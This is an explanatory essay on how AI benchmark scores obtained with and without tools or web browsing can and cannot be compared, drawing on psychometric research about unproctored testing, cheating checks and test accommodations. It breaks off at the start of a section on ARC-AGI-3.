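# Comparing AI evaluation scores obtained with and without tools or browsing

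## The same test with and without tools: what changes and what comparable means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with nearly every release, and readers use them to rank the models. But a model can take the same benchmark with or without tools. In the no-tools condition, which some researchers call closed-book, it relies on its weights (the numbers set during training) and the reasoning it writes out before answering. In the with-tools condition, it can also use outside resources such as web search or a program that runs code. Scores with tools tend to be higher, by amounts that vary a good deal between models, and a careless comparison can easily mix the two.

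The problem of comparing scores from tests taken under different conditions is older than AI. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring people with tests, have long had to ask how scores change when pupils move from paper to a screen, or when job applicants take an unproctored test, with no supervisor to stop them looking things up. Much of the vocabulary for AI scores can come from their work.

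A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of Python. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This exchange is called a tool call. Browsing is a chain of tool calls in which the model searches, opens a page, reads it and searches again. The harness is the software that passes the model its questions, offers it the tools and manages its memory.

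Four benchmarks matter most here. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, some with images. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has hard multiple-choice science questions. Its Diamond subset contains 198 that, according to Anthropic, specialists answer correctly and most other people do not. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, has short factual questions, each with one short answer. BrowseComp's questions require finding information that is on the open web but hard to locate.

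### A misreading on Humanity's Last Exam

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with them. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on August 13, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. DeepSeek's own card, copied in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, lists HLE scores of 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them.

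DeepSeek's model trails Mythos Preview by 14.1 points without tools and by 4.7 points with tools. It appears to lead by about three points only when a reader compares its with-tools score (60.0) with Mythos Preview's no-tools score (56.8).

The two models also differ in tool gain, a model's score with tools minus its score without them on the same questions. The pairs of scores on the two companies' cards give these gains, in percentage points.

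| Model (developer) | HLE, no tools | HLE, with tools | Tool gain | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 | DeepSeek |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 | DeepSeek |
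| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (DeepSeek) | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | DeepSeek |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 40.5 | 54.7 | 14.2 | DeepSeek |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 | Anthropic |

The gains differ partly because a model that already scores well has fewer wrong answers left to fix, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. DeepSeek's model missed 57.3% of the questions without tools, and its gain equals about 30% of that shortfall. Mythos Preview's gain equals about 18% of its own shortfall. DeepSeek's model may know less and search better, its harness may have been more generous, or its searches may have turned up leaked answers more often. Two total scores per model aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

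The newest scores make the misreading easier because they are often reported either with tools or without, but not both. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The results table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives HLE scores only with tools: 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score is 7.5 points below Mythos Preview's with-tools score, but a reader who compared it with Mythos Preview's no-tools score of 56.8% would think the two models were about level.

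Two scores labeled "with tools" may still not be comparable, because the label covers many different conditions. A condition is everything fixed about how a test is taken: the tools, the budget of time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the instructions and the software. For HLE, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, page fetching, code execution and a way to call tools from inside its own code. The test software condensed earlier work every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of three million tokens. Anthropic also blocked sites known to discuss HLE, and another Claude model graded the answers. DeepSeek names no tools for HLE, and the note on settings in Unsloth's copy of the card covers only the coding tasks.

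Such omissions are common. In late October 2026, eleven of the sixteen entries on LLM Reference's leaderboard *HLE With Tools* had "Not recorded" in the harness field. One of the fuller entries, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, lists a command line, a browser, a few blocked sites, and OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader. Anthropic used a different set of tools and a different grader, yet both results are called "HLE with tools".

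Terminal-Bench 2.0, where every model has tools, gives some idea of how much other test conditions can affect scores. It sets tasks at a computer's command line, and Mythos Preview scored 82% under the normal limits. When Anthropic raised the time limit to four hours, roughly four times the original, and applied the maintainers' latest fixes to the tasks, the score rose to 92.1%. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Some of the increase may come from the repaired tasks rather than the extra time, but both increases are larger than Mythos Preview's 4.7-point lead over DeepSeek's model on HLE with tools. That lead is therefore much less secure than the 14.1-point lead without tools, because there is less for two laboratories to do differently when models have no tools.

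### Level, order and meaning

Adding or removing tools can change a model's score, the ranking of models, or what the score means. People tend to conflate these effects, but in practice one can occur without the others.

Adding tools can change the level of models' scores without changing their order. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, getting 60, 50 and 40 right without tools and 80, 70 and 60 right with them. Every score rises by 20 points and the order stays the same. This makes no difference to a buyer who just wants the best of the three, but it matters to one who requires a score of at least 65, because none of the models qualifies without tools and two qualify with them.

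Models' rankings often change with tools as well. DeepSeek's model trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 7.1 points without tools and leads it by 2.1 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is second of the four models in Anthropic's table without tools and last with them. Both changes may partly reflect differences between harnesses rather than models. Anthropic took its competitors' figures from their own system cards or from public leaderboards, so its table mixes several companies' test runs, and the with-tools figure for Opus 4.8 matches one that LLM Reference traces to an Anthropic launch in May.

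A better example is ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 tasks in which a model must find a tiny button or menu item in a high-resolution screenshot. Anthropic ran its own models with the same tools and averaged five runs. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.7%. With Python tools for cropping and analysing the image, they scored 82.4% and 83.1%. Opus's 0.7-point lead with tools is too small to be meaningful, since sampling error on a test of this size is about a point for each model. But Sonnet's 7.3-point lead disappeared, and differences between laboratories can't explain the change.

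A change in what the scores mean is harder to see, because the totals don't necessarily show it. Two scores mean the same thing when they reflect the same construct, which is the ability or knowledge the test is meant to measure. In an invented example, two models take a test with five questions asking for obscure facts and five asking for long derivations. They take it first without tools, then with web search under a tight token budget. With search, the models find most of the facts but use up tokens they needed for the derivations.

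| | Facts right (of 5) | Derivations right (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no tools | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B, no tools | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Model A, with search | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Model B, with search | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both models' total scores are the same with and without search, and so is their order, so anyone who looked only at the totals would say that search made no difference. Yet the no-tools score mostly measures reasoning, and the with-search score mostly measures looking things up. The no-tools result of five derivations against three gives decent support for "Model A reasons better than Model B", at least for a test this small, while the with-search result of one against none gives hardly any. The numbers are contrived to make the totals match exactly, but it is not unusual for a tool to help on some questions and hurt on others, and the total does not show this.

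In real tests, removing tools usually changes both the score and what it measures. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with search and other tools, and 24.0% on the same questions with no tools and extended reasoning switched off. Without tools, the test no longer measured how well the model browses. Anthropic ran it that way to estimate how many answers had leaked into the training data, but even for that purpose the score was ambiguous, because the model deduced the answer in some long responses.

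Whether tools should be allowed is more debatable on ScreenSpot-Pro. A model that can crop and enlarge a screenshot has an easier job than one that must pick out the same button from the full image. If the score is meant to measure raw visual acuity, the tools spoil the measurement. If it is meant to measure the ability to operate a computer, where a model could have such tools anyway, the with-tools score may be the better measure. Evaluators therefore need to specify what the score is for, since this can't be determined from the test alone.

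### Comparability belongs to a conclusion

In educational testing, the standard definition of comparability is "the commonality of score meaning across testing conditions" (Bennett, 2003, *Online Assessment and the Comparability of Score Meaning*). In Bennett's example, it should not matter to pupils whether they take a test on paper or on a computer, or on a large screen or a small one. People may use the scores interchangeably to the extent that results stay the same across such conditions. Psychometricians have a formal requirement of this kind called measurement invariance, which holds when test takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score whatever the condition.

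Testers want screen size to have no effect on scores, but developers add web search to change what a model can do. Scores with and without tools are therefore rarely interchangeable, and a broader definition of comparability is more useful. *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"*, a chapter by DePascale and Gong, treats comparability as a question of validity, that is, of which inferences a score can support. The chapter appears in *Comparability of Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, a volume by Berman, Haertel and Pellegrino from the US National Academy of Education.

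DePascale and Gong imagine one test form given under two sets of conditions. In the first, all pupils work under strict time limits with few accommodations, such as aids for a disability. In the second, everyone may finish, and many accommodations are available. Scores from the first are probably not comparable with scores from the second. Whether scores obtained under the same conditions are comparable with each other depends, they argue, on the question someone wants to answer about the pupils, and this is true of both sets of conditions. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. A score is not purer or more honest because the model worked without tools, or automatically more realistic because it had them.

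Comparability is the degree to which AI scores from different conditions support the same conclusion. Scores can therefore be comparable for one purpose but not for another. In the example of the three models, the same model scores highest in both conditions, but different models pass a threshold of 65.

DePascale and Gong also show that two tests can differ even when their questions are the same. They count the paper and computer versions of a state's reading test as the same test, but they count it as a different test once the state has released it and schools give it when they choose, because the timing and conditions change what a given score implies. They list familiarity with the tools as another threat to comparability. This applies fairly directly to AI, since a model trained on one search tool may do worse in a harness that offers another, even on the same questions.

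Bennett (2020) writes in *Interpreting Test-Score Comparisons* that comparisons are strongest when similar groups take the same measure under substantively the same conditions at the same point in time, and that they weaken as these things diverge. The date can matter for AI too, because the web a model searches in November differs from the one it searched in April. When conditions differ, Bennett wants testers to identify each difference, estimate its effect as far as they can, and match the strength of their claim to the evidence.

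Bennett gives the example of a 2011 American writing test on which eighth-grade girls outscored boys. The result supports the claim that girls in that grade scored higher when composing essays online and on demand. The broader claim that girls write better than boys needs more evidence, from other grades, from writing on paper and from other kinds of writing. Bennett advises against claiming that girls received better writing instruction, because that presumes a cause the test was not designed to show.

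The HLE scores show that Mythos Preview answered a larger share of the questions without tools than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 did, each in its developer's own test. It is plausible that Mythos Preview is also better at expert questions when both models can search, but confirming this would require a run with the same tools, budget and grader. The scores don't establish that DeepSeek has taught its model to search better than Anthropic has. DeepSeek's model gained 17.3 points with tools and Anthropic's gained 7.9, but the two were tested in different harnesses, one of them undescribed, so the gap can't be attributed to training.

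## Evidence from people tested without supervision

Since at least 2001, researchers have compared scores from the unproctored internet tests that employers and universities set with scores from proctored tests, where a supervisor watches in the room or through a camera. This is the closest human parallel to running a model with and without tools. The parallel is loose because evaluators know when a model has a search tool, but not whether a person at home is using one.

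### How much scores rise

*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) pooled 109 comparisons from 49 studies, with 100,434 people. Unproctored scores were higher by 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.31. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing by it makes tests with different marking scales comparable. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.20 would move someone from the middle of the proctored group to about its 58th percentile, and the ends of the interval correspond to about the 54th and 62nd percentiles.

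The difference was significantly smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find online. According to the literature review in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025), searchability was the only characteristic that significantly affected the difference in the meta-analysis. Whether the stakes were high, whether the testers took measures against cheating, and whether people worked on paper or on a computer had no significant effect.

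The result for stakes is surprising, since a job applicant has more reason to cheat than a paid volunteer. It may mean that people look things up even when little depends on the score. Steger and colleagues also suggested that people are less anxious when nobody is watching, which could raise scores without cheating. But anxiety should affect reasoning tests as well as tests with searchable answers, so it doesn't easily explain why the difference is bigger on the searchable ones.

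In a 2014 experiment summarized by Scherrer and colleagues, Karim and colleagues tested searchability directly. They randomly assigned 295 Americans to take tests with or without video recording. On questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test, the unrecorded group scored higher and cheated more. The two groups did equally well on Raven's matrices, where test takers work out which shape completes an abstract pattern.

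This probably explains why different branches of the research seem to disagree. Scherrer and colleagues found nine studies of intelligence tests, most using reasoning tasks, and five reported no difference between proctored and unproctored scores. They also found 14 studies since 2018, mostly of university exams, that compared performance. People did worse under supervision in nine of them. In one exam study of 510 students, the unproctored advantage grew over the semester. The researchers who ran it thought the students were getting better at cheating. If so, the gain depended on skill at using outside help as well as access to it.

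Home and test center differ in the desk, the computer and the noise as well as in supervision. Several studies have separated the effect of these other differences from that of supervision by moving people home and keeping the supervisor. *Are Large-Scale Test Scores Comparable for At-Home Versus Test Center Testing?* (2024) describes a randomized trial and an observational study of a large admissions test with remote proctoring, and neither found a significant difference in scores. According to ETS's *At Home Testing*, the home version of the GRE is also supervised, with a human proctor monitoring every session, and is identical to the test-center version.

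In *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores*, 4,405 trainee orthopedic surgeons took an American exam, some with a proctor in the room and some with a remote one. The remote group got on average 0.75 fewer questions right out of 267, a difference that could easily be chance, so location alone seems to matter very little.

Removing supervision doesn't always raise scores, even on a test of knowledge. Zinn, Landrock and Gnambs (2020), in *Web-based and mixed-mode cognitive large-scale assessments in higher education*, randomly assigned 17,473 German students to take a science test on paper under supervision, on a laptop under supervision, or alone over the web. At equal ability, students working alone scored slightly lower, by 0.87 points out of 36 compared with paper and by 0.48 compared with the supervised laptops. They had at most 29 minutes and received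 20 euros whatever they scored, so they had little time to look up answers and no financial reason to. Many students refused to take part, more of them in the supervised groups, and the researchers corrected for this statistically.

Unsupervised scores were also noisier in that study, which an evaluator who looked only at the averages would miss. Their reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, was 0.71, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 in the supervised groups.

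### When some questions change and others don't

The studies in the meta-analysis did not report measurement invariance, so their averages do not show whether the tests still measured the same thing without a supervisor. Scherrer and colleagues designed an experiment partly to address this.

The researchers recruited 226 people in Germany in the spring of 2025 through a website that pays research volunteers. The test took about two and a half hours and covered reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed and divergent thinking (coming up with many original ideas). Of the people who agreed to be recorded on camera, the researchers randomly chose 74 to record and left the other 75 unrecorded. A third group of 77 had declined to be recorded.

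Invariance held for reasoning, processing speed and divergent thinking, but not for memory. A phone helps most on memory tasks, because a test taker can photograph a list of numbers and read it back. In the recordings, the researchers saw three of the 74 people cheat, by methods that included photographing the screen and writing notes.

The details only partly fit the idea that cheating distorted the memory test. Two memory tasks were easier for both unrecorded groups, one was harder for both, and the fourth gave mixed results. If cheating were the only cause, all four should have become easier. Overall performance also did not differ between the three groups. The unrecorded groups did slightly better on memory and slightly worse on reasoning and speed, but almost none of these differences was statistically significant. Perhaps some people concentrate harder when they know they are being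 recorded.

The experiment was better suited to detecting large effects than small ones. With about 75 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 0.16 standard deviations, so the experiment would miss a true gap of 0.20, the average in the meta-analysis, more than half the time. Participants also had little incentive to cheat, because everyone received the same payment regardless of score.

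An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Scherrer and colleagues objected that a test of invariance compares whole groups, while usually only a few people cheat. If four people in a group of 75 each gained one standard deviation by cheating, the group's average would rise by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Scherrer and colleagues agreed, and suggested that later studies also try to identify the individuals who cheat.

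Larger studies with real job applicants are fairly reassuring, at least for the years before chatbots. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Using Invariance to Examine Cheating in Unproctored Ability Tests*, examined each question on a strictly timed hiring test in two samples of 24,750 and 9,615 applicants. Eight of the 30 questions differed between proctored and unproctored testing, but some were slightly easier with a proctor and others slightly easier without one. Widespread cheating would tend to make questions easier without a proctor. Even tiny differences are statistically detectable in samples this large, so the eight differences probably matter less than their number suggests.

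*Comparing proctored and unproctored cognitive ability testing in high stakes personnel selection* (Norrøne and Nordmo, 2025) covers 487 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces who took tests both with and without supervision. Their proctored and unproctored results were similar, even on a word test whose answers were moderately searchable, although a few individual results looked implausible. The time limit may have limited cheating, since an applicant who stops to search has less time for the remaining questions.

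### Whether people keep their rank

A university that wants to know which students learned most cares more about their rank order than their average score. The meta-analysis had much less data on rank order. An earlier version of the paper by Steger and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.58 between proctored and unproctored scores, from five studies with 1,280 people. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Steger and colleagues describe the changes in rank order as considerable.

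But people's rankings also change when they retake a test under the same conditions. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024), in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, studied two commercial hiring tests with test-retest correlations of only 0.62 and 0.59. Ordinary noise could therefore account for much of the change in rankings, but the interval around 0.58, from 0.38 to 0.78, is too wide to tell how much.

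Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, studied an American university that closed in the middle of the spring 2020 semester because of COVID-19. Students who had already taken exams in person took the rest online without supervision. Across 18 courses and about 2,000 students, the correlation between in-person and online scores was 0.59. As a baseline, the correlation between scores from the first and second halves of ordinary semesters, when every exam was in person, was 0.74, which is about as high as could be expected. In the nine courses with data from both kinds of semester, the correlation was 0.63 in spring 2020 and 0.74 in ordinary semesters, and the difference was not statistically significant.

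Chan and Ahn argue that students' rank order matters more than their raw scores, because a lecturer can easily correct inflated scores by moving the grade boundaries. They also looked for signs that weak students had cheated most. If they had, the relationship between in-person and online scores would have flattened among students with low in-person scores, but it stayed linear. This doesn't rule out cheating that was spread evenly across the class, but it suggests that cheating had not greatly changed how students ranked.

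*Unmonitored Online Exams* compares two sections of a psychology course, one with 153 students who took the final exam in person in spring 2022 and one with 160 who took it online and unmonitored in spring 2023. The online scores were significantly higher. Scores on in-person exams earlier in the semester correlated strongly with scores on the in-person final but only weakly with scores on the online one. ChatGPT, released between the two finals in November 2022, is an obvious possible explanation, but a comparison of two different groups of students in one course can't separate the effect of chatbots from the effect of leaving students unmonitored.

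### What chatbots changed

Before chatbots, cheating on a reasoning test took some effort. A search engine was little help with a new logic problem, so an applicant needed a willing friend who was good at such tests. Hickman and colleagues point out that a chatbot removes most of this effort.

In late 2023, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two hiring tests and compared the results with those of 9,253 real applicants on the quantitative test and 38,896 on the verbal test. The verbal test asks whether a statement about a short passage is true, false or impossible to determine. GPT-4 averaged about 19.5 out of 24, so an applicant who copied its answers would have scored near the 95th percentile. On the quantitative test, which asks for the missing number in a series, GPT-4 averaged about 6 out of 20, which would have put the applicant around the 12th percentile.

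That exception ended with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Hickman tested it in a follow-up and found that it also did well on quantitative questions. Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* quotes Hickman's conclusion that "few, if any, unproctored tests will remain safe". Models have improved a great deal since then, so scores on almost any written test could now be greatly inflated.

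The inflation researchers have actually observed among job applicants is far smaller. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool, 2026) compared large archives of applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test from before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes were close to zero and did not all go in the same direction.

One reason may be that few applicants used the technology. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,675 applicants in the third quarter of 2024 for *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*. Fewer than 3% said they had used generative AI, though up to 19% reported using it in combination with other resources such as search engines. Reported use was higher among the 3,356 applicants surveyed a year later. Warning applicants about the consequences reduced reported use. Applicants are unlikely to admit to cheating, so the true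 figures could well be higher. Virginia Tech mentions an industry survey suggesting that nearly a third of applicants use language models on such tests.

Potential score inflation can be much larger than observed inflation when few applicants use a chatbot. An average applicant who rises to the 95th percentile gains about 1.6 standard deviations. If 3% of applicants made that jump, the overall mean would rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, which an employer would hardly notice. If 19% did, it would rise by about 0.3, and Dabdoub and Pool should have been able to detect an effect of that size. Either far fewer than 19% of applicants handed the whole test to a chatbot, or those who did gained much less than they could have.

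Cheating can still do a lot of damage even if it barely changes the mean score. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 30 average ones use a chatbot to reach the 95th percentile. Only about 48 of the honest applicants will score that high, so nearly four in ten of the top scorers will have cheated. This would be a serious problem for an employer who interviews the highest scorers first.

The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes research covering more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. In courses with a lot of writing and programming, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's launch, mostly because of unsupervised homework.

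The headline of eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50%* (2026) refers to an economics class at Brown University. The professor, Roberto Serrano, had announced take-home exams for spring 2026, then grew suspicious of the midterm results and held the final in person. Average scores fell from 96% to 48%. AI use is a very plausible explanation, but it's not the only difference between the two exams, so the 48-point drop isn't a clean measure of what AI added. According to the article, 86 students had signed up for a course that normally attracts 30 at most, probably because of the take-home exams. The 48% average also covers only the students who took the final.

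### Retesting under supervision

Employers were using verification testing to deal with this problem well before chatbots. Every applicant takes the first test unproctored, and some, usually those who did well, take a second one under supervision. Makransky and Glas note in *Unproctored Internet test verification* (2011) that international guidelines recommend this when the stakes are high. Verification testing keeps most of the savings of online testing because only a few people need a supervisor.

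The hard part is deciding how big a drop is suspicious, since honest people don't get exactly the same score twice. The simplest approach is to divide the drop by the amount of noise to expect in it:

z = (unproctored score − proctored score) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. If z is above 1.64, only about one honest person in 20 would show a drop that large by chance.

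When a test is short, even quite a large drop in score can go unflagged. The publisher of the number-series test that Hickman and colleagues used reports a reliability of 0.70. At that reliability, each score has a standard error of about 0.55 standard deviations, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.77. A candidate's score would have to fall by nearly 1.3 standard deviations to be flagged, so a fall from the 84th percentile to the 50th (one standard deviation) would be missed. The same cutoff would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest candidates.

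When only high scorers are retested, even the honest ones will tend to score lower, because some of them did well the first time partly through luck. An employer who ignores this will accuse too many people of cheating.

Researchers have tried to make the retest more informative by using the individual answers as well as the total score. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable both sets of answers would be if the person's ability had stayed the same with how probable they would be if it had changed. The cumulative-sum method, described in *Using Cumulative Sum Statistics to Detect Inconsistencies in Unproctored Internet Testing*, keeps a running total of how far the answers differ from those predicted from the first test. Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues (2020) compared five statistics for detecting cheating in *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests*. Makransky and Glas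 had a computer choose each question based on earlier answers and stop when the evidence was strong enough. In their simulations, this made the retest almost four times shorter without catching fewer cheats.

Checks on real job applicants have usually found little cheating. Nye, Do and colleagues, in *Two-step testing in employee selection*, retested 856 applicants from nine European countries on perceptual speed and found no evidence of cheating. Scherrer and colleagues cite two other selection studies. In one, with about 3,500 applicants, between 0.3% and 2.2% of scores looked suspicious. In the other, with 425 applicants, 5% to 12% did. Some of those would be false alarms. All of these studies predate chatbots, and a retest today might well find more cheating.

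### From people to models

The finding about searchability should apply fairly directly to AI models. Web search ought to help a model a lot with an obscure fact that is on some web page, and much less with a derivation nobody has published. But searchability is too narrow a concept even for people, now that they can use chatbots. Scherrer and colleagues prefer the term "cheatability", which covers any kind of outside help. A missing-number puzzle can't be searched for, but a model with a code interpreter may solve it by trying many rules in a few seconds. Evaluators should therefore sort questions by which available tools could help with them.

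Outside help can change what a test measures for people, as it can for models. A test of memory for numbers no longer measures memory if the person photographs the list, but access to a search engine hardly changes what Raven's matrices measure.

*Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes a recent experiment that is much closer to AI evaluation than the other experiments with people. Two groups of graduate students could each use AI tools in one of their two midterms, and the researchers recorded their screens. Scores improved with AI, but only for students who were well prepared. If models work the same way, the stronger ones should gain more from tools. The Humanity's Last Exam scores don't show this pattern, since DeepSeek's model gained the most but ranked only sixth of nine without tools. However, those scores come from different harnesses. Still, it seems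 evaluators can't assume that tools add the same amount to every score.

The figure of 0.20 does not carry over to AI evaluations, because it averages together people who got help and people who didn't, in unknown proportions. Assuming cheating explains the whole difference, cheaters gained an average of about two standard deviations if one person in ten cheated, or 0.4 if half did. Someone evaluating an AI model assigns the tools and can have the harness log every call, so they don't have to guess when the model had help. A lower score without tools is not evidence that the model was dishonest, since it had permission to use them.

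A model is also much easier to test twice than a person. A person who sees the same question again may remember it, so researchers need a parallel version of the test or a second group of people, and both add noise. A model's weights stay the same between runs, so as long as the harness clears its memory, it can take exactly the same questions with and without tools, as many times as the evaluator's budget allows. Evaluators can therefore give every model a verification test, whereas an employer has to choose which candidates to call back for one.

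AI evaluators lack a large number of test takers. Steger and colleagues had 1,280 people for their correlation between settings and still got a wide interval. With nine independent models, a correlation of 0.58 between no-tools and with-tools scores would have a nearly useless 95% interval, from about −0.14 to 0.90. In practice the uncertainty would be greater, because several models from one company are hardly independent. An evaluator with 2,500 questions can measure one model's tool gain quite precisely, but nine such gains are a weak basis for predicting how much tools will help the next model.

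## Choosing the testing condition that fits the claim

Whether an evaluator should give a model tools depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Most uses of AI benchmarks involve one of four claims: what a model knows unaided, what it can do for users who have tools, that it lacks some dangerous capability, or how it compares with people.

### Knowledge and usefulness

A claim about the knowledge a model gained in training needs a no-tools test. With web search, a model that gained little may do about as well on SimpleQA as one that gained a lot. That knowledge still matters when a model has to work offline or detect an error on a web page.

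Even without tools, a score may not measure knowledge alone. If wrong answers aren't penalized, a model does best by guessing whenever it is unsure, so an evaluator who cares about knowledge should count admissions of ignorance separately from errors. Reasoning can also substitute for memory, as it did in some of Mythos Preview's long answers on BrowseComp without tools. Limiting response length would make such a test a purer measure of recall.

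For a claim about usefulness, the model should be tested with the tools and software its users have, and on a budget they would pay for. A law firm choosing a research assistant has no reason to care whether the model or the search engine did the work, but it should care if the published score came from a far more generous setup than it will buy. Anthropic's budget of up to three million tokens for HLE with tools is probably more than most customers would pay for.

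### Aids that remove a barrier and aids that replace a skill

Most hard benchmarks test several skills at once. A chemistry question on GPQA might require an obscure constant, some calculation and a long chain of reasoning. An evaluator who wants to measure only the reasoning has to decide which aids to allow. Schools also have to decide which aids to allow when they test pupils with disabilities.

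A test accommodation is a change to the usual conditions for a particular pupil, such as a Braille booklet or extra time. DePascale and Gong explain that, under the American professional standards for testing, a change is an accommodation only if the test still measures the same construct. The resulting scores should also be comparable enough to pool with everyone else's. A blind pupil given a printed reasoning test will score close to zero, however well they reason. Braille removes that barrier, so the score measures reasoning better even though the conditions are less uniform.

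Other aids do the pupil's work. DePascale and Gong describe intense debates among American states over whether someone may read a reading test aloud to pupils. Reading aloud replaces the skill being tested if the test measures decoding (turning print into words), but it may only remove a barrier if the test measures comprehension.

Calculators cause the same problem. On a long division test, a calculator does the work the pupil is supposed to do. On a physics test where pupils have to work out which forces act on a sliding block and then multiply some awkward numbers, it mostly saves time, unless the teacher also wants to know whether they can calculate by hand.

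Researchers often check an accommodation by looking for a differential boost, meaning that it helps the pupils it was designed for more than it helps everyone else:

differential boost = (gain of pupils who face the barrier) − (gain of pupils who don't)

Suppose two groups of pupils, one weak at arithmetic and one strong, take both tests with and without a calculator. These are invented average scores out of 100.

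| Test and group | No calculator | Calculator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, weak at arithmetic | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Physics, strong at arithmetic | 70 | 73 | 3 |
| Arithmetic, weak at arithmetic | 40 | 95 | 55 |
| Arithmetic, strong at arithmetic | 80 | 97 | 17 |

The differential boost on the physics test is 17 points, which fits the idea that poor arithmetic was hiding some pupils' knowledge of physics. But the boost is even larger on the arithmetic test, at 38 points, although the calculator invalidates that test by supplying the skill being measured. A differential boost is therefore good evidence for allowing a tool only once the tester has decided, on other grounds, that the barrier the tool removes isn't part of what the test should measure.

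With the aid, the two groups score two points apart on the arithmetic test, so the scores barely distinguish them any more. A physics test should still separate pupils who know a lot of physics from those who know little, whatever calculators they have.

Sireci, Scarpati and Li's review of experiments, *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities* (2005), found that in practice extra time tended to help pupils with and without disabilities, though those with disabilities gained more. If extra time helps nearly everyone, the original limit probably made the test measure speed in everyone, and it may be better to relax the limit for all. Massachusetts has done this. According to DePascale and Gong, its state tests have no time limit except that pupils must finish a session within the school day.

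Scores can also depend on whether the test-taker has practiced with the aid. Ellington combined 54 studies of school calculators in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (2003). Pupils' calculation and problem solving improved when they used calculators in both lessons and the test, but results were mixed when they used them only in lessons. Similarly, a model that learned to solve problems with a code interpreter might do worse without it than a model that learned without one.

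Web search replaces the skill that a recall test measures. On a reasoning test, it could either replace the skill or supply a missing fact that keeps the model from using it. For example, a model may be able to solve a thermodynamics problem but not know the boiling point of a solvent. Searching for the boiling point leaves the reasoning to the model, but a search that finds a worked solution does not. The evaluator can often avoid the need for search by including the constants in the question, much as physics exams come with a formula sheet.

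The evaluator could also look for a differential boost across questions instead of across pupils. The evaluator would first ask the model, without tools, for each fact that the questions depend on, then sort the questions by whether the model knew the facts. Suppose search raises accuracy from 25% to 70% on the questions with a missing fact, but only from 70% to 75% on the rest. Search is then mostly filling in facts. If accuracy on the rest rose to 95%, search would probably be supplying reasoning or whole solutions. The drawback is that an expert has to list the facts behind every question.

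The ScreenSpot-Pro scores show how this can go wrong with models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 without tools, but tools for cropping and analyzing screenshots raised Opus's score by 25.4 points and Sonnet's by 17.4. Opus may have gained more because the tools removed a barrier for it. But if the test is supposed to measure visual acuity, the weaker model would gain more for the same reason that the weaker pupils did on the arithmetic test.

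### The argument over memory on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. A model plays turn-based puzzle games on a grid without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so wasted actions lower the score.

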